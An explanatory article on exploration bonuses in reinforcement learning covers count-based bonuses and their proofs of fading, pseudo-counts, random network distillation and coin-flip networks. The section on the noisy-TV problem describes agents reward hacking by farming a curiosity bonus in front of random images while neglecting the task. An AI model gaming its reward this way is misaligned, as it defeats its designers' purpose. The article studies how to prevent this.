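# Vanishing exploration bonuses and the noisy-TV problem in reinforcement learning

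## What an exploration bonus is and what it should leave unchanged

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. An exploration bonus is an extra reward that the agent generates for itself when it meets something new, surprising or instructive. Designers add one when the reward for the task comes too rarely to guide learning. Some bonuses shrink as the agent learns, but if a bonus never shrinks, the agent may keep collecting it and leave the task undone. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the standard example of an agent that stops to watch a television showing random pictures.

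### Policies, returns and the best policy

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a loop between agent and environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment, such as its position in a maze or a frame of a video game, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward. The outcome may be random. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a certain next state with probability 0.7 and, when it does, gives a reward of 5. This loop is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

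A policy is the agent's rule for acting. For each state it gives an action, or a probability for each available action, and training consists of changing the policy. To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. That number is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, and as γ approaches 1 the agent gives distant rewards nearly as much weight as immediate ones. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after a hundred further steps counts for about 0.37. A reward of c at every step adds up to c/(1 − γ) = 100c.

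An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as any other policy's from every state, and there can be several. In this set-up, the designer conveys their intentions only through the reward, so adding to it risks changing which policies are optimal.

### Why random exploration fails when rewards are rare

A new agent does not know what its actions are worth and has to try them. Yuan compares the agent to a gambler in front of several slot machines with unknown odds. A gambler who plays them all equally wastes money on bad machines, but one who settles early on the machine that has paid best so far may miss a better one.

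The simplest compromise is ε-greedy. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action it currently rates highest, and otherwise it picks one at random. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, call this "dithering" and object that the agent keeps trying actions it already knows to be bad. They also warn that learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states.

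A chain of N states shows why finding a reward by guessing can take a number of episodes that grows exponentially with N. In the version in *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017), each state offers two actions. One moves the agent to the next state, and the other ends the episode (the current run at the task). Only the last state gives a reward. Until the agent reaches that state, it has seen no reward and has no basis for preferring either action, so it guesses at every step.

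*Langevin DQN* (2020) analyzes a similar task, in which a treasure chest lies N correct moves away. A guessing agent reaches the chest with probability 1/2^N per episode, so its first success takes 2^N episodes on average, which is about a thousand for N = 10, a million for N = 20, and more than a quadrillion for N = 50. The value of ε makes no difference, because before the first success the "greedy" choices are no better informed than the random ones. The task also gives a small penalty of 0.01/N for each correct move. This makes the task harder, because the only feedback before the first success discourages moving toward the treasure.

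The chain is an artificial example of a common difficulty. A maze may give a reward only at the exit, and a robot arm may have to complete a long sequence of movements before it receives any reward. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is notoriously hard for the same reason.

### The combined reward

A bonus gives the agent something to learn from in the long stretches between task rewards. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the combination in its usual form:

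combined reward = task reward + β × bonus

The task reward defines what the designer wants done, and the weight β sets how much a unit of bonus is worth in task reward. Researchers mostly call the task reward "extrinsic reward" and the bonus "intrinsic reward". The second term comes from psychology, and *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the idea to Harlow's 1950 observation that monkeys work at puzzles without being rewarded.

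Suppose the agent on the chain receives a bonus for reaching states it has rarely seen. The first time it chooses correctly, it collects the bonus for reaching a new link, and learning makes that choice more likely. Soon it reaches the second link routinely and can experiment from there, then from the third. Because each new link brings its own reward, the agent no longer needs N lucky guesses in a row. The bonus also counts toward the return, which includes future rewards, so the agent will accept a few unrewarded or penalized steps to reach a place where it expects something new. Osband and colleagues call this foresight deep exploration, and dithering lacks it.

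Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) saw the effect in a simulated maze of nine rooms in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received a curiosity bonus, which rewarded them for observations that their own model predicted badly, typically learned to reach it every time. In a preliminary trial on five Atari games with rare rewards, the same team set β to 0.01 without tuning it, and scores improved in four of the five.

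*Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most methods use a fixed, hand-tuned bonus weight β, and that a badly weighted bonus can leave an agent worse at its task than no bonus at all. If β is too small, the bonus may have little effect on the agent's behavior, and if it is too large, the bonus may outweigh the task reward. Tuning cannot fully solve this problem. If one activity permanently earns a higher bonus than another, an agent with a fixed β will keep choosing it even when the other earns more task reward, provided the difference in task reward is small enough.

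### Two demands, and three ways to meet the second

An exploration bonus must steer exploration early in training without changing which final policy is best. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) set out both requirements in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They justify the second by noting that adding a bonus alters the decision problem, so a bonus that persists can bias the trained policy away from the optimum of the original task.

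Encouraging exploration and leaving the optimal policy unchanged are independent requirements. A bonus of zero leaves the optimal policy unchanged but does nothing to encourage exploration. A constant bonus at every step also leaves the policy unchanged if the task never ends, but where episodes can end early, it rewards the agent for staying alive. Burda and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 for every step survived is enough by itself to produce high scores in the Atari game Breakout. This side effect helps in Breakout, but in a task that the agent should finish quickly, the same bonus would reward delay.

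The second demand is called optimality preservation, which means that every policy that is best with the bonus is also best without it. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) uses the term in this sense. Designers can achieve this, or come close, in three ways.

One way to keep an exploration bonus from permanently changing the agent's objective is to let the bonus vanish. For example, it might shrink each time the agent repeats an action in a given state, and tend to zero as experience accumulates. The bonus is useful because, early in training, the combined reward may favour quite different policies from the task reward alone. In the limit only the task reward matters, provided the bonus fades wherever the agent might settle.

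A designer can also give the bonus a mathematical form that cannot change the optimal policy, even at full strength. The known forms reward the agent for changes in a score called a potential. The agent gains reward when the potential rises and loses the same amount when it falls back, so going in circles adds no net reward.

The remaining option is to train the final policy without the bonus. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) uses one or more exploratory policies, each trained on its own bonus, and updates a separate base policy to maximise only the task reward. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) also separates the exploration policy from the task policy in its comparison of 24 intrinsic rewards. This separation keeps the bonus out of the final policy's objective, but the bonus still affects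 the data that policy learns from. If the exploration policy spends most of its time in states that are useless for the task, the task policy gets very little useful data.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Many bonuses reward the agent in some way for being uncertain, and that uncertainty can be of two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data removes it. A guest in an unfamiliar kitchen does not know which drawer holds the forks, but can find out by opening a few. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment and remains however much data the agent collects. Someone who has watched a fair die land ten thousand times is no better at guessing the next roll.

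Exploration is useful only against epistemic uncertainty. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) proves a version of this for an agent that chooses among several options and learns about each by trying it. The paper derives the exploration bonus from the best decision rule available to the agent, and shows that this bonus never rises when an option's observations become noisier. An agent with clean observations could add random noise to them itself and then copy any strategy open to an agent with noisy observations, so noise cannot raise the value of observing an option. A bonus for surprise, by contrast, tends to grow as the noise increases.

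The two kinds are harder to separate in practice because a learning program can detect only that its prediction was wrong. Burda and colleagues add that an environment can cause trouble without being random, since a weak model, a poor learning algorithm or a partial view of the state can make regular events permanently unpredictable to the agent.

### The noisy-TV problem

An agent that gets a bonus for new or unpredictable observations comes across a television that shows random pictures. The next picture is still new or unpredictable no matter how long the agent watches, so the agent keeps getting the bonus. It stays in front of the screen and neglects its task.

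The noisy-TV problem is nearly as old as artificial curiosity. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to Schmidhuber's 1991 work, which used prediction errors directly as rewards. Better prediction does not solve the problem, because even a perfect model of a random process cannot predict the next outcome. In an example from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026), a random display earns several kinds of bonus even though its rule is fully known from the start. The television stands for any source of random observations, including a faulty sensor. Hou and colleagues distinguish a television that is already running when the agent arrives from one that the agent turns on by pressing a button.

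The noisy-TV problem is a case of reward hacking, in which an agent maximises the reward as written against the purpose for which it was written. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping categories. In one, the reward signal is flawed, so the agent can score well without achieving the goal. In the other, a glitch or omission in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge. The noisy TV belongs in the first category, because nothing in the environment is broken and the combined reward really is higher in front of the screen. The task reward may well describe the task perfectly, but the bonus that the designer added to aid learning introduces a flaw. The agent settles into whatever keeps the bonus coming, at the expense of the task, and this behaviour can be called bonus farming. The repair has to start with what the bonus rewards, or with keeping the bonus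 from influencing the final policy.

### Desk or TV

A small example shows the problem. An agent chooses between two actions, Desk and TV, at every step, forever. Desk gives a task reward of 0.2 and always produces the same observation. TV gives a task reward of 0 and shows one of ten pictures, each with probability 1/10 regardless of what came before. The weight β is 1.

The best policy is always to choose Desk, whatever the value of γ, because no choice affects what is available at the next step and each step at the TV gives up 0.2. One visit to each option reveals everything about the task rewards, so a bonus that gets the agent to try both is no longer needed after two steps. From then on, with β = 1, the combined reward favours the TV at any step where its expected bonus exceeds the Desk's by more than 0.2.

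With the ordinary TV, the agent needs about 29 viewings on average to see all ten pictures. After that, every picture is familiar, although which one comes next is still random. In a variant, the TV never repeats a picture, so every picture is new to the agent.

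## Count-based bonuses and the proof that they fade

One way to make an exploration bonus fade is to tie it to the visit count n(s,a), the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. Because this count never decreases, a bonus proportional to 1/√n(s,a) can only shrink. The square root comes from statistics, where the typical error of an average of n independent samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

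### From a margin of error to a bonus

A bandit is a task with a single state and several actions, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Each arm pays a random amount between 0 and 1, with an average that the agent does not know. After n tries of an arm, the agent can average the n payoffs, but bad luck may have made that average too low. The Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality limits the chance of an error of size u or more:

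P(observed average ≤ true average − u) ≤ e^(−2nu²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small probability δ and solving for u gives

u = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

So the true average is below the observed average plus u with probability at least 1 − δ. For any fixed δ, the margin u halves when the number of tries quadruples. With δ = 0.05, it is about 0.12 after 100 tries and 0.06 after 400.

*Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) uses this margin as a bonus. Its algorithm, UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), sets δ to 1/t⁴ at step t, which makes the margin √(2 ln t / n), and plays the arm with the highest sum of observed average and margin. Researchers call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty, because the agent rates each arm as highly as the data plausibly allow. Playing the top-rated arm either yields a high reward or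 brings its rating down. An agent that underrates an arm may never play it again, and so may never correct the error.

The UCB1 agent picks an arm whose true average is Δ below the best arm's only if some observed average is off by more than its margin, or if twice the arm's own margin still exceeds Δ. Errors larger than the margin are rare enough to account for only a handful of plays, however long the agent runs. At play t, the second condition no longer holds once the agent has played the arm 8 ln t/Δ² times. Auer and colleagues conclude that in T plays the agent chooses this arm at most 8 ln T/Δ² + 1 + π²/3 times on average. The agent's regret, the total reward it loses by not always playing the best arm, therefore grows only with the logarithm of T. The theorem assumes that payoffs stay between 0 and 1 and that each arm's true average stays constant.

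Random exploration has to fade as well. Under ε-greedy with a constant ε, regret grows in proportion to T. Auer and colleagues show that shrinking ε in proportion to 1/t restores logarithmic regret, but the designer must then know a lower bound on Δ.

### Counting in a task with many states

When there are several states, the worth of an action depends partly on where it leads, so the agent has to plan. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, extend the idea with an algorithm called MBIE-EB, for "model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus". The agent records the average reward R̂(s,a) and the frequency T̂(s′|s,a) with which each next state s′ has followed. It then solves

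Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + β/√n(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. Q(s,a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q. Because the bonus sits inside the equation, a rarely tried action several steps away also raises the Q of the actions that lead to it.

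For S states and A actions, Strehl and Littman set

β = √(ln(2SAm/δ)/2) / (1 − γ)

where m is a cap on the counts. This is the bandit margin again, but 1/(1 − γ) times as wide, because a return can reach 1/(1 − γ) when single rewards reach 1.

Their theorem covers every Markov decision process with a finite number of states S and actions A, and with rewards between 0 and 1. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of the optimal return from its current state at all but a limited number of steps. That number is polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If the computation per step is also polynomial, researchers call the algorithm PAC-MDP, for "probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes".

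Ignoring logarithms and constants, the theorem's limit on bad steps is S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶), which is 200 billion for ten states, two actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The best lower bound that Strehl and Littman knew of, SA/(ε(1 − γ)), is 2,000. The theorem also does not restrict when the bad steps occur, so an agent may act well for a long time, reach a part of the environment it has never seen, and start making mistakes again. Because the theorem compares the agent with the best policy from its current state, an irreversible early mistake does not count against it later.

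In this theorem the bonus stops falling at β/√m, above zero, because the algorithm ignores everything it observes after the m-th visit to a state–action pair. Strehl and Littman impose this cutoff mainly for the proof, and report that a very large or infinite m performed better in experiments.

Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, bound regret instead. This measure is stricter in one respect. PAC-MDP lets an agent lose up to ε at every step forever, but regret grows more slowly than the total number of steps T only if the average loss shrinks to zero. Their algorithm, UCBVI ("upper confidence bound value iteration"), is for tasks that restart after every H steps. Before each episode, the agent adds a bonus to the reward of every state–action pair and plans backward from the last step, using the transition frequencies it has seen. In the simpler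 of two versions, the bonus is 7HL/√n(s,a), where L is a logarithmic term that depends on T.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, an episode length H that the agent knows, and a known, deterministic reward between 0 and 1. Azar and colleagues add that unknown, random rewards would pose no real difficulty. Regret here is the sum, over K episodes, of the difference between the optimal policy's expected reward and that of the policy the agent used. With probability at least 1 − δ,

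regret ≤ 20 H^(3/2) L √(SAK) + 250 H²S²A L²

with L = ln(5HSAT/δ). Apart from the logarithms, the right-hand side grows as √K, so the average loss per episode tends to zero.

The other version replaces the worst-case factor H in the bonus with the spread of the estimated values of the next states. Its regret is of order √(HSAT), up to logarithms, and no algorithm can achieve a better order. This regret bound holds only once T reaches H³S³A. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, report that algorithms that learn a model of the environment now reach the optimal rate even when data are very scarce. It is still unknown whether algorithms without a model can do this while still using less memory.

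Bonuses with such guarantees start out very large. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a simple form of the UCBVI bonus, 2H√(ln(SAHK/δ)/n). With ten states, two actions, 1,000 episodes of ten steps and δ = 0.05, the bonus exceeds 10, the highest total reward possible in an episode, for the first 60 visits to a state-action pair. In *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) tightened the bonus and the constants in the analysis and found that the algorithm performed significantly better in practice.

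### How much a small bonus can cost

A short argument shows why a bonus need not reach zero to become harmless. Suppose that every bonus, already multiplied by β, lies between 0 and ε. Let π* be the best policy for the task and π⁺ the best policy for the combined reward. Then:

- The combined return of π* is at least its task return, because no bonus is negative.
- The combined return of π⁺ is at least that of π*, because π⁺ is the best policy for the combined reward.
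- The combined return of π⁺ exceeds its task return by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

Together these give

task return of π* ≤ task return of π⁺ + ε/(1 − γ)

so the bonuses cost the agent at most ε/(1 − γ) of task return.

The remaining bonuses often don't reduce the task return. With finitely many states and actions, only finitely many policies assign one action to each state, so a positive gap separates the best task return from the next-best one. Once ε/(1 − γ) is smaller than that gap, π⁺ must be optimal for the task.

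The Desk and TV example shows that the bound can be exact. With γ = 0.99, always choosing Desk returns 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20 and always choosing TV returns 0. The bound, 100ε, is smaller than this gap of 20 when ε is below 0.2, which is also when no bonus for the TV can outweigh the Desk's reward.

Strehl and Littman use the same inequality to handle the bonus that stops shrinking at β/√m. They choose m large enough that β/(√m(1 − γ)) is at most a quarter of the designer's tolerance.

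### How much bonus an agent can collect

An agent might try to farm a count-based bonus by moving around so as to collect as much of it as possible. There is a limit to what it can gain. Let the agent receive 1/√n on its n-th visit to a state–action pair. If it visits one pair N times, it collects

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N ≤ 2√N

The inequality holds because 1/√k is never more than 2(√k − √(k − 1)), and these differences add up to 2√N. Over T steps the agent divides its visits among SA pairs. Since √N flattens as N grows, the total is largest when it divides them equally, with T/(SA) visits to each. The total is then at most

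SA × 2√(T/(SA)) = 2√(SA·T)

Dividing by T gives an average bonus of at most 2√(SA/T) per step, which tends to zero whatever the agent does. With 20 state-action pairs, the average over a million steps is below 0.009. An agent that spends 10,000 steps in front of the TV collects about 199 in bonuses, while the same number of steps at the Desk would have given it 2,000 in task reward.

The regret bound for UCBVI depends on the same sum. Azar and colleagues show that, apart from smaller terms, the agent's regret is at most proportional to the bonuses along its path plus its estimation errors, and that both are of the same order. The bonus therefore measures how much reward the agent might still be losing because it knows too little, and the total of these possible losses grows only as √T.

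An exploration bonus can be a poor guide to exploration even when its long-run average is zero. Viteri and colleagues study an agent that maximizes only a count-based bonus on its observations. The long-run average bonus is zero under every policy, yet over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes the total bonus skips the one choice that would have given the agent important information.

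### Bonuses fade only where the agent goes

The last calculation averages along the agent's path. A pair that the agent never visits keeps its full bonus, even if the agent has visited similar pairs. Caron and colleagues say that count-based bonuses treat each pair as an independent cell, whereas the decay rate of information-gain bonuses depends on how smooth the environment is.

So the ε/(1 − γ) bound may never apply, because it requires every bonus to be small. Strehl and Littman instead call a pair "known" after m visits and consider two cases. If the agent's current policy is likely to reach an unknown pair soon, the policy may be poor, but each visit to an unknown pair raises its count, so at most SA·m such visits can occur. If the policy is unlikely to reach an unknown pair, the agent will mostly see pairs with small bonuses and accurate estimates, so its estimate of the policy's return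 is nearly right. Because the agent is optimistic, that estimate is also at least as high as the true optimal return. The policy must then be close to optimal, even though large bonuses remain elsewhere.

This argument depends on optimism. A large bonus in an unvisited place does no harm if the agent chose something that really is as good instead. But if the bonus was too small to make up for an estimate that was too low by chance, the agent may have passed over the best option.

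### How fast a bonus may fade

A bonus that fades quickly distorts the task for less time, but it may disappear before the agent has enough data. *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (Kolter and Ng, 2009) studies a "Bayesian exploration bonus" of β/(1 + n), where the count n includes imaginary visits that express the agent's prior beliefs. With β = 1 and no imaginary visits, this bonus is 0.01 after 99 visits, while 1/√n is still about 0.1.

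Kolter and Ng compare their agent with an ideal Bayesian agent that starts from the same beliefs and plans perfectly, taking into account what it will learn. The ideal agent explores only as much as it expects will increase its return within its planning horizon H. One more observation changes its estimated transition probabilities by at most 2/(1 + n) in total, so the value of further learning falls at the same rate. With β = 2H², Kolter and Ng prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their agent comes within ε of the ideal agent's return on all but a polynomial number of steps.

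That ideal agent may settle on the wrong action, and so may Kolter and Ng's. They prove that if a bonus never exceeds β/n^p, for constants β and p > 1/2, then in some environment the agent falls short of the optimum by more than a fixed amount ε₀ at an unlimited number of steps, with probability above 0.15. An algorithm with such a bonus is therefore not PAC-MDP. The theorem is slightly narrower than their summary of it, which covers any bonus that decays faster than 1/√n. A bonus of 1/(√n ln n), for instance, decays faster than 1/√n but does not stay below β/n^p for any p > 1/2. The theorem's environment may also depend on β, and ε₀ shrinks as β grows. For p = 1, their proof gives ε₀ = 3/(64β).

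The proof uses a two-armed bandit. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, and the other gives a known reward slightly below 3/4. The typical error of the observed average shrinks as 1/√n, so a bonus that shrinks as 1/n^p, with p > 1/2, eventually becomes too small to make up for this error. An unlucky run can then make the better arm look worse even with its bonus. The agent switches to the known arm and never switches back, because it learns nothing new from that arm.

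The agent can also give up on the Desk for good if the Desk's reward is random. Suppose the Desk gives 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, and the alternative is a chair that is known to give 0.15 and carries no bonus. With a bonus of 1/(1 + n), the agent gives up on the Desk for good if its first six rewards there are all 0, which has a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 26%. With 1/√n, it takes 45 zeros in a row, and the chance that the agent ever gives up on the Desk, after this or any other unlucky sequence, is below one in a thousand.

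The faster rate can still work better in practice. Kolter and Ng tested both rates on a chain of five states, in which each action had the opposite effect with probability 0.2. They tuned β separately for each algorithm, and over 500 trials their algorithm earned more reward than MBIE-EB. The best β was 2.5 for both, far below the 72 that their theorem required. They describe the bandit used in the proof against the faster rate as a fairly extreme case with only a small loss, and caution that the chain is too small for a rigorous comparison.

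### A fixed weight or a growing logarithm

When the bonus shrinks as exactly 1/√n, β determines whether it covers the error. By the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, an observed average is too low by β/√n or more with probability at most e^(−2β²), which is 0.14 for β = 1 and 0.0003 for β = 2. This bound does not depend on n, so an agent with a fixed β always runs some risk of permanently rejecting a good action. Strehl and Littman keep the risk below δ by making β large enough for all the estimates the agent will ever form, and the cap m keeps the number of those estimates finite.

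UCB1 removes the risk in another way. Its bonus √(2 ln t / n) contains the total number of steps t, so the bonus of a neglected arm slowly rises until the agent tries that arm again. Modirshanechi (2023), in *Curiosity-driven exploration*, points out that the MBIE-EB bonus lacks this logarithm. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers an even larger bonus for UCBVI. It includes a term that grows as a power of the number of episodes, which keeps the agent exploring late in training.

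Because of the logarithm, the agent never stops returning to inferior arms. Auer and colleagues cite a 1985 proof by Lai and Robbins that this is unavoidable. Under mild conditions, a strategy that does well across a whole family of bandits must try each inferior arm a number of times that grows at least in proportion to ln T. Under UCB1, an inferior arm's bonus hovers around Δ, the gap between that arm and the best one, because the agent becomes willing to try the arm again when the bonus reaches that level. The bonus therefore does not tend to zero, although the share of steps that the agent spends on the arm does.

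### Counting visits to the television

In the Desk and TV example, an agent with β = 1 receives a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of times it has chosen that action. The TV's bonus falls to 0.2 after 25 visits. The Desk's task reward of 0.2 is then enough to outweigh it, and the agent never chooses TV again. The agent gives up 5 units of task reward over those 25 visits.

The Desk also has a bonus, which delays the last visits to the TV. The agent makes its 20th visit only after choosing the Desk more than 1,100 times, and its 25th after choosing it almost 59,000 times. The table compares three bonuses for an agent that always picks the action with the higher sum of task reward and bonus.

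| Bonus | TV visits in the first 1,000 steps | In the first million | In total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + n) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/√n | 19 | 25 | 25 |
| √(2 ln t / n) | about 130 | about 660 | no limit |

For any weight β, the bonus β/√n falls to 0.2 after 25β² visits. The guarantee in Strehl and Littman's theorem requires a β of more than 300 when γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05. With that weight, the agent does eventually stop watching the TV, but the bonus takes more than two million visits to fall to 0.2.

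None of these figures depends on what the TV shows. The count goes up by one each time the agent chooses TV, whether the picture is familiar, new or pure static, so the agent cannot get a larger bonus by watching something less predictable. Randomness affects only how much data the agent needs, and the Chernoff–Hoeffding margin already allows for the most variable payoffs possible between 0 and 1. The version of UCBVI that measures spread gives a larger bonus only where the value of the next state varies more. The TV's pictures all have the same value, so once the agent's value estimates reflect this, the variety of pictures adds nothing to the bonus. Even where values do vary, the bonus shrinks as the count rises.

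This immunity depends on what the designer counts as a state. If the picture on the screen is part of the state, the ordinary TV produces ten states and the Desk adds one more. With two actions in each state, the agent has 22 counts instead of two, so the bonus still fades, but more slowly. On the TV that never repeats a picture, every viewing leads to a state in which both counts are zero, so the bonus stays at its maximum for as long as the agent watches. Exact states also rarely recur in video games or camera images, so researchers working with them replace the visit count with a pseudo-count computed from a learned model.

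## Counting in large state spaces, where the fading can fail

An Atari 2600 game shows the agent images of 210 by 160 pixels, and one moving enemy can make an image differ from every earlier one. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that exact visit counts are therefore almost always zero. The bonus stays at its maximum almost everywhere, so it gives the agent no direction. A useful substitute for the count must treat similar images as repeats, and whether the bonus fades depends on which images it treats as similar.

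### Pseudo-counts from a density model

A density model assigns a probability to each image on the basis of the images it has trained on so far. Bellemare and colleagues derive a count from how much that probability changes. Let ρ be the probability of an image just before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability just after. If the model were simply counting, with N̂ sightings of this image among n̂ in total, then

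ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

Solving these two equations for N̂ gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the model assigns an image a probability of 0.02. If seeing the image once more raises this to 0.03, the pseudo-count N̂ is about 2. If the probability rises only to 0.021, N̂ is about 20, because the model had little left to learn about the image. The agent's bonus is β/√(N̂ + 0.01), where the 0.01 keeps the bonus finite for new images.

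Bellemare and colleagues tested the formula on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The chicken waited and crossed in alternating stretches of 250,000 frames. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and grew roughly in proportion to the number of crossings, but it stayed well below the true count, which reached 1,285. They also proved that the ratio of pseudo-count to true count settles at a fixed value, but only if each new image changes the model by an amount that shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of images so far.

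### Hashing

In *#Exploration*, Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) convert each image into a short code and count how often each code occurs. Their simplest method, SimHash, computes k random weighted sums of the pixel values and keeps only the sign of each. Images with the same k signs share a count n, and the bonus is β/√n.

The code length k determines which images count as the same. If the angle between two images, treated as vectors, is θ degrees, each sign in their codes differs with probability θ/180. Two images one degree apart therefore share a code with probability (179/180)^k, which is 91% for k = 16, 24% for k = 256 and 6% for k = 512.

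Tang and colleagues found that codes can be too short or too long. In the game Frostbite, the agent scored 2,869 without a bonus, 4,683 with k = 256 and only 1,117 with k = 512. At k = 512, the codes captured trivial details, so nearly every image counted as new. In Venture, k = 16 lowered the score from 121 to 0, but k = 512 gave the best result, 306. The right code length therefore depends on the game, and a designer can find it only by trying several.

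### Random network distillation

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduces RND, which replaces the explicit count with a prediction error. RND feeds each image x to two neural networks. The target network has fixed random weights and turns the image into a list of numbers, f(x). The predictor network trains on the images the agent has visited and learns to output the same numbers. The bonus is the predictor's squared error, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖², which tends to be large for images unlike those in its training data.

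Prediction error can come from randomness, a limited model or imperfect training, as well as from a lack of data. RND removes the error due to randomness because the target network always gives the same output for the same image. It also removes the error due to a limited model because the predictor can have an architecture capable of copying the target. It does not remove the error due to imperfect training.

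The method does not control how fast the error falls. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, compared several bonuses with true counts in a 42-by-42 grid that the agent saw only as images. RND's bonus followed the counts loosely, and for often-visited states it fell faster than 1/√n. This is a concern because, by Kolter and Ng's result, an agent whose bonus fades too quickly may settle on the wrong action. A pseudo-count based on PixelCNN, a neural density model, did worse and gave the same bonus to states visited once and states visited 25 times.

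Two later variants use random targets to make the bonus more consistent. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) replaces the single target network with several. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target from a normal distribution. Its analysis of how the bonus converges assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which may not hold for similar images.

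### Coin-flip networks

Lobel and colleagues designed their own method to make its bonus fall as 1/√n. Each time the agent sees a state, the program flips d fair coins, records each as +1 or −1, and trains a network to predict the results from the state. The flips differ from visit to visit, so the network cannot predict them exactly. For each coin, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of its flips for that state.

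The size of this average reveals the count. A single flip has mean 0 and variance 1, so the average of n flips has an expected square of 1/n. After three visits, for example, the three flips of one coin agree with probability 1/4, which gives a squared average of 1. Otherwise the squared average is 1/9. The expected value is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/3. Averaging over d coins reduces the noise, and the square root gives the bonus:

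bonus = √(‖f(s)‖²/d) ≈ 1/√n

Lobel and colleagues used 20 coins, which typically puts the estimate of 1/n off by about 30% when n is large. In the grid, this bonus matched the true counts far better than RND or PixelCNN did. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) applies the method to language-model reasoning, where nearly every internal representation may be unique.

### Results on Montezuma's Revenge

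Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test for these methods. The first level has 24 rooms, and agents without a bonus explored few of them. Bellemare and colleagues' pseudo-count agent regularly passed through 15 rooms after 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600 by 100 million frames. Tang and colleagues' agent scored only 238 with their best hash of the screen image, but it also reached 6,600 with a hash designed by hand from the game's internal memory.

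RND averaged 8,152, above the human average of 4,753, and its best run scored 17,500. But it trained on about two billion frames, roughly 20 times as many as the pseudo-count agent. When Lobel and colleagues gave RND, PixelCNN and coin-flip networks the same training budget and underlying agent, all three performed similarly.

Later systems have beaten these scores. Agent57 (2020) beat the standard human score in all 57 games of the usual Atari benchmark. Go-Explore (2021) went much further in Montezuma's Revenge by saving places it had reached and returning to them before exploring from there.

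### When unseen states look familiar

A substitute count that generalizes too much removes the bonus from places the agent has never been. In the Freeway test, the pseudo-count for crossing the road rose slightly while the chicken was only waiting, because images of the two situations share features.

Lobel and colleagues' analysis of a linear coin-flip network can be used to calculate the effect. Suppose each state has two features, "has the key" and "is at the door", each 0 or 1. The agent has had the key away from the door 100 times, has been at the door without the key 100 times, and has never been at the door with the key. The network effectively counts each feature separately, so its expected inverse count for the state with both features is 1/100 + 1/100 = 1/50. This unvisited state therefore gets a pseudo-count of 50 and a bonus of 0.14 instead of 1, even though it may be the state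 in which the agent can open the door.

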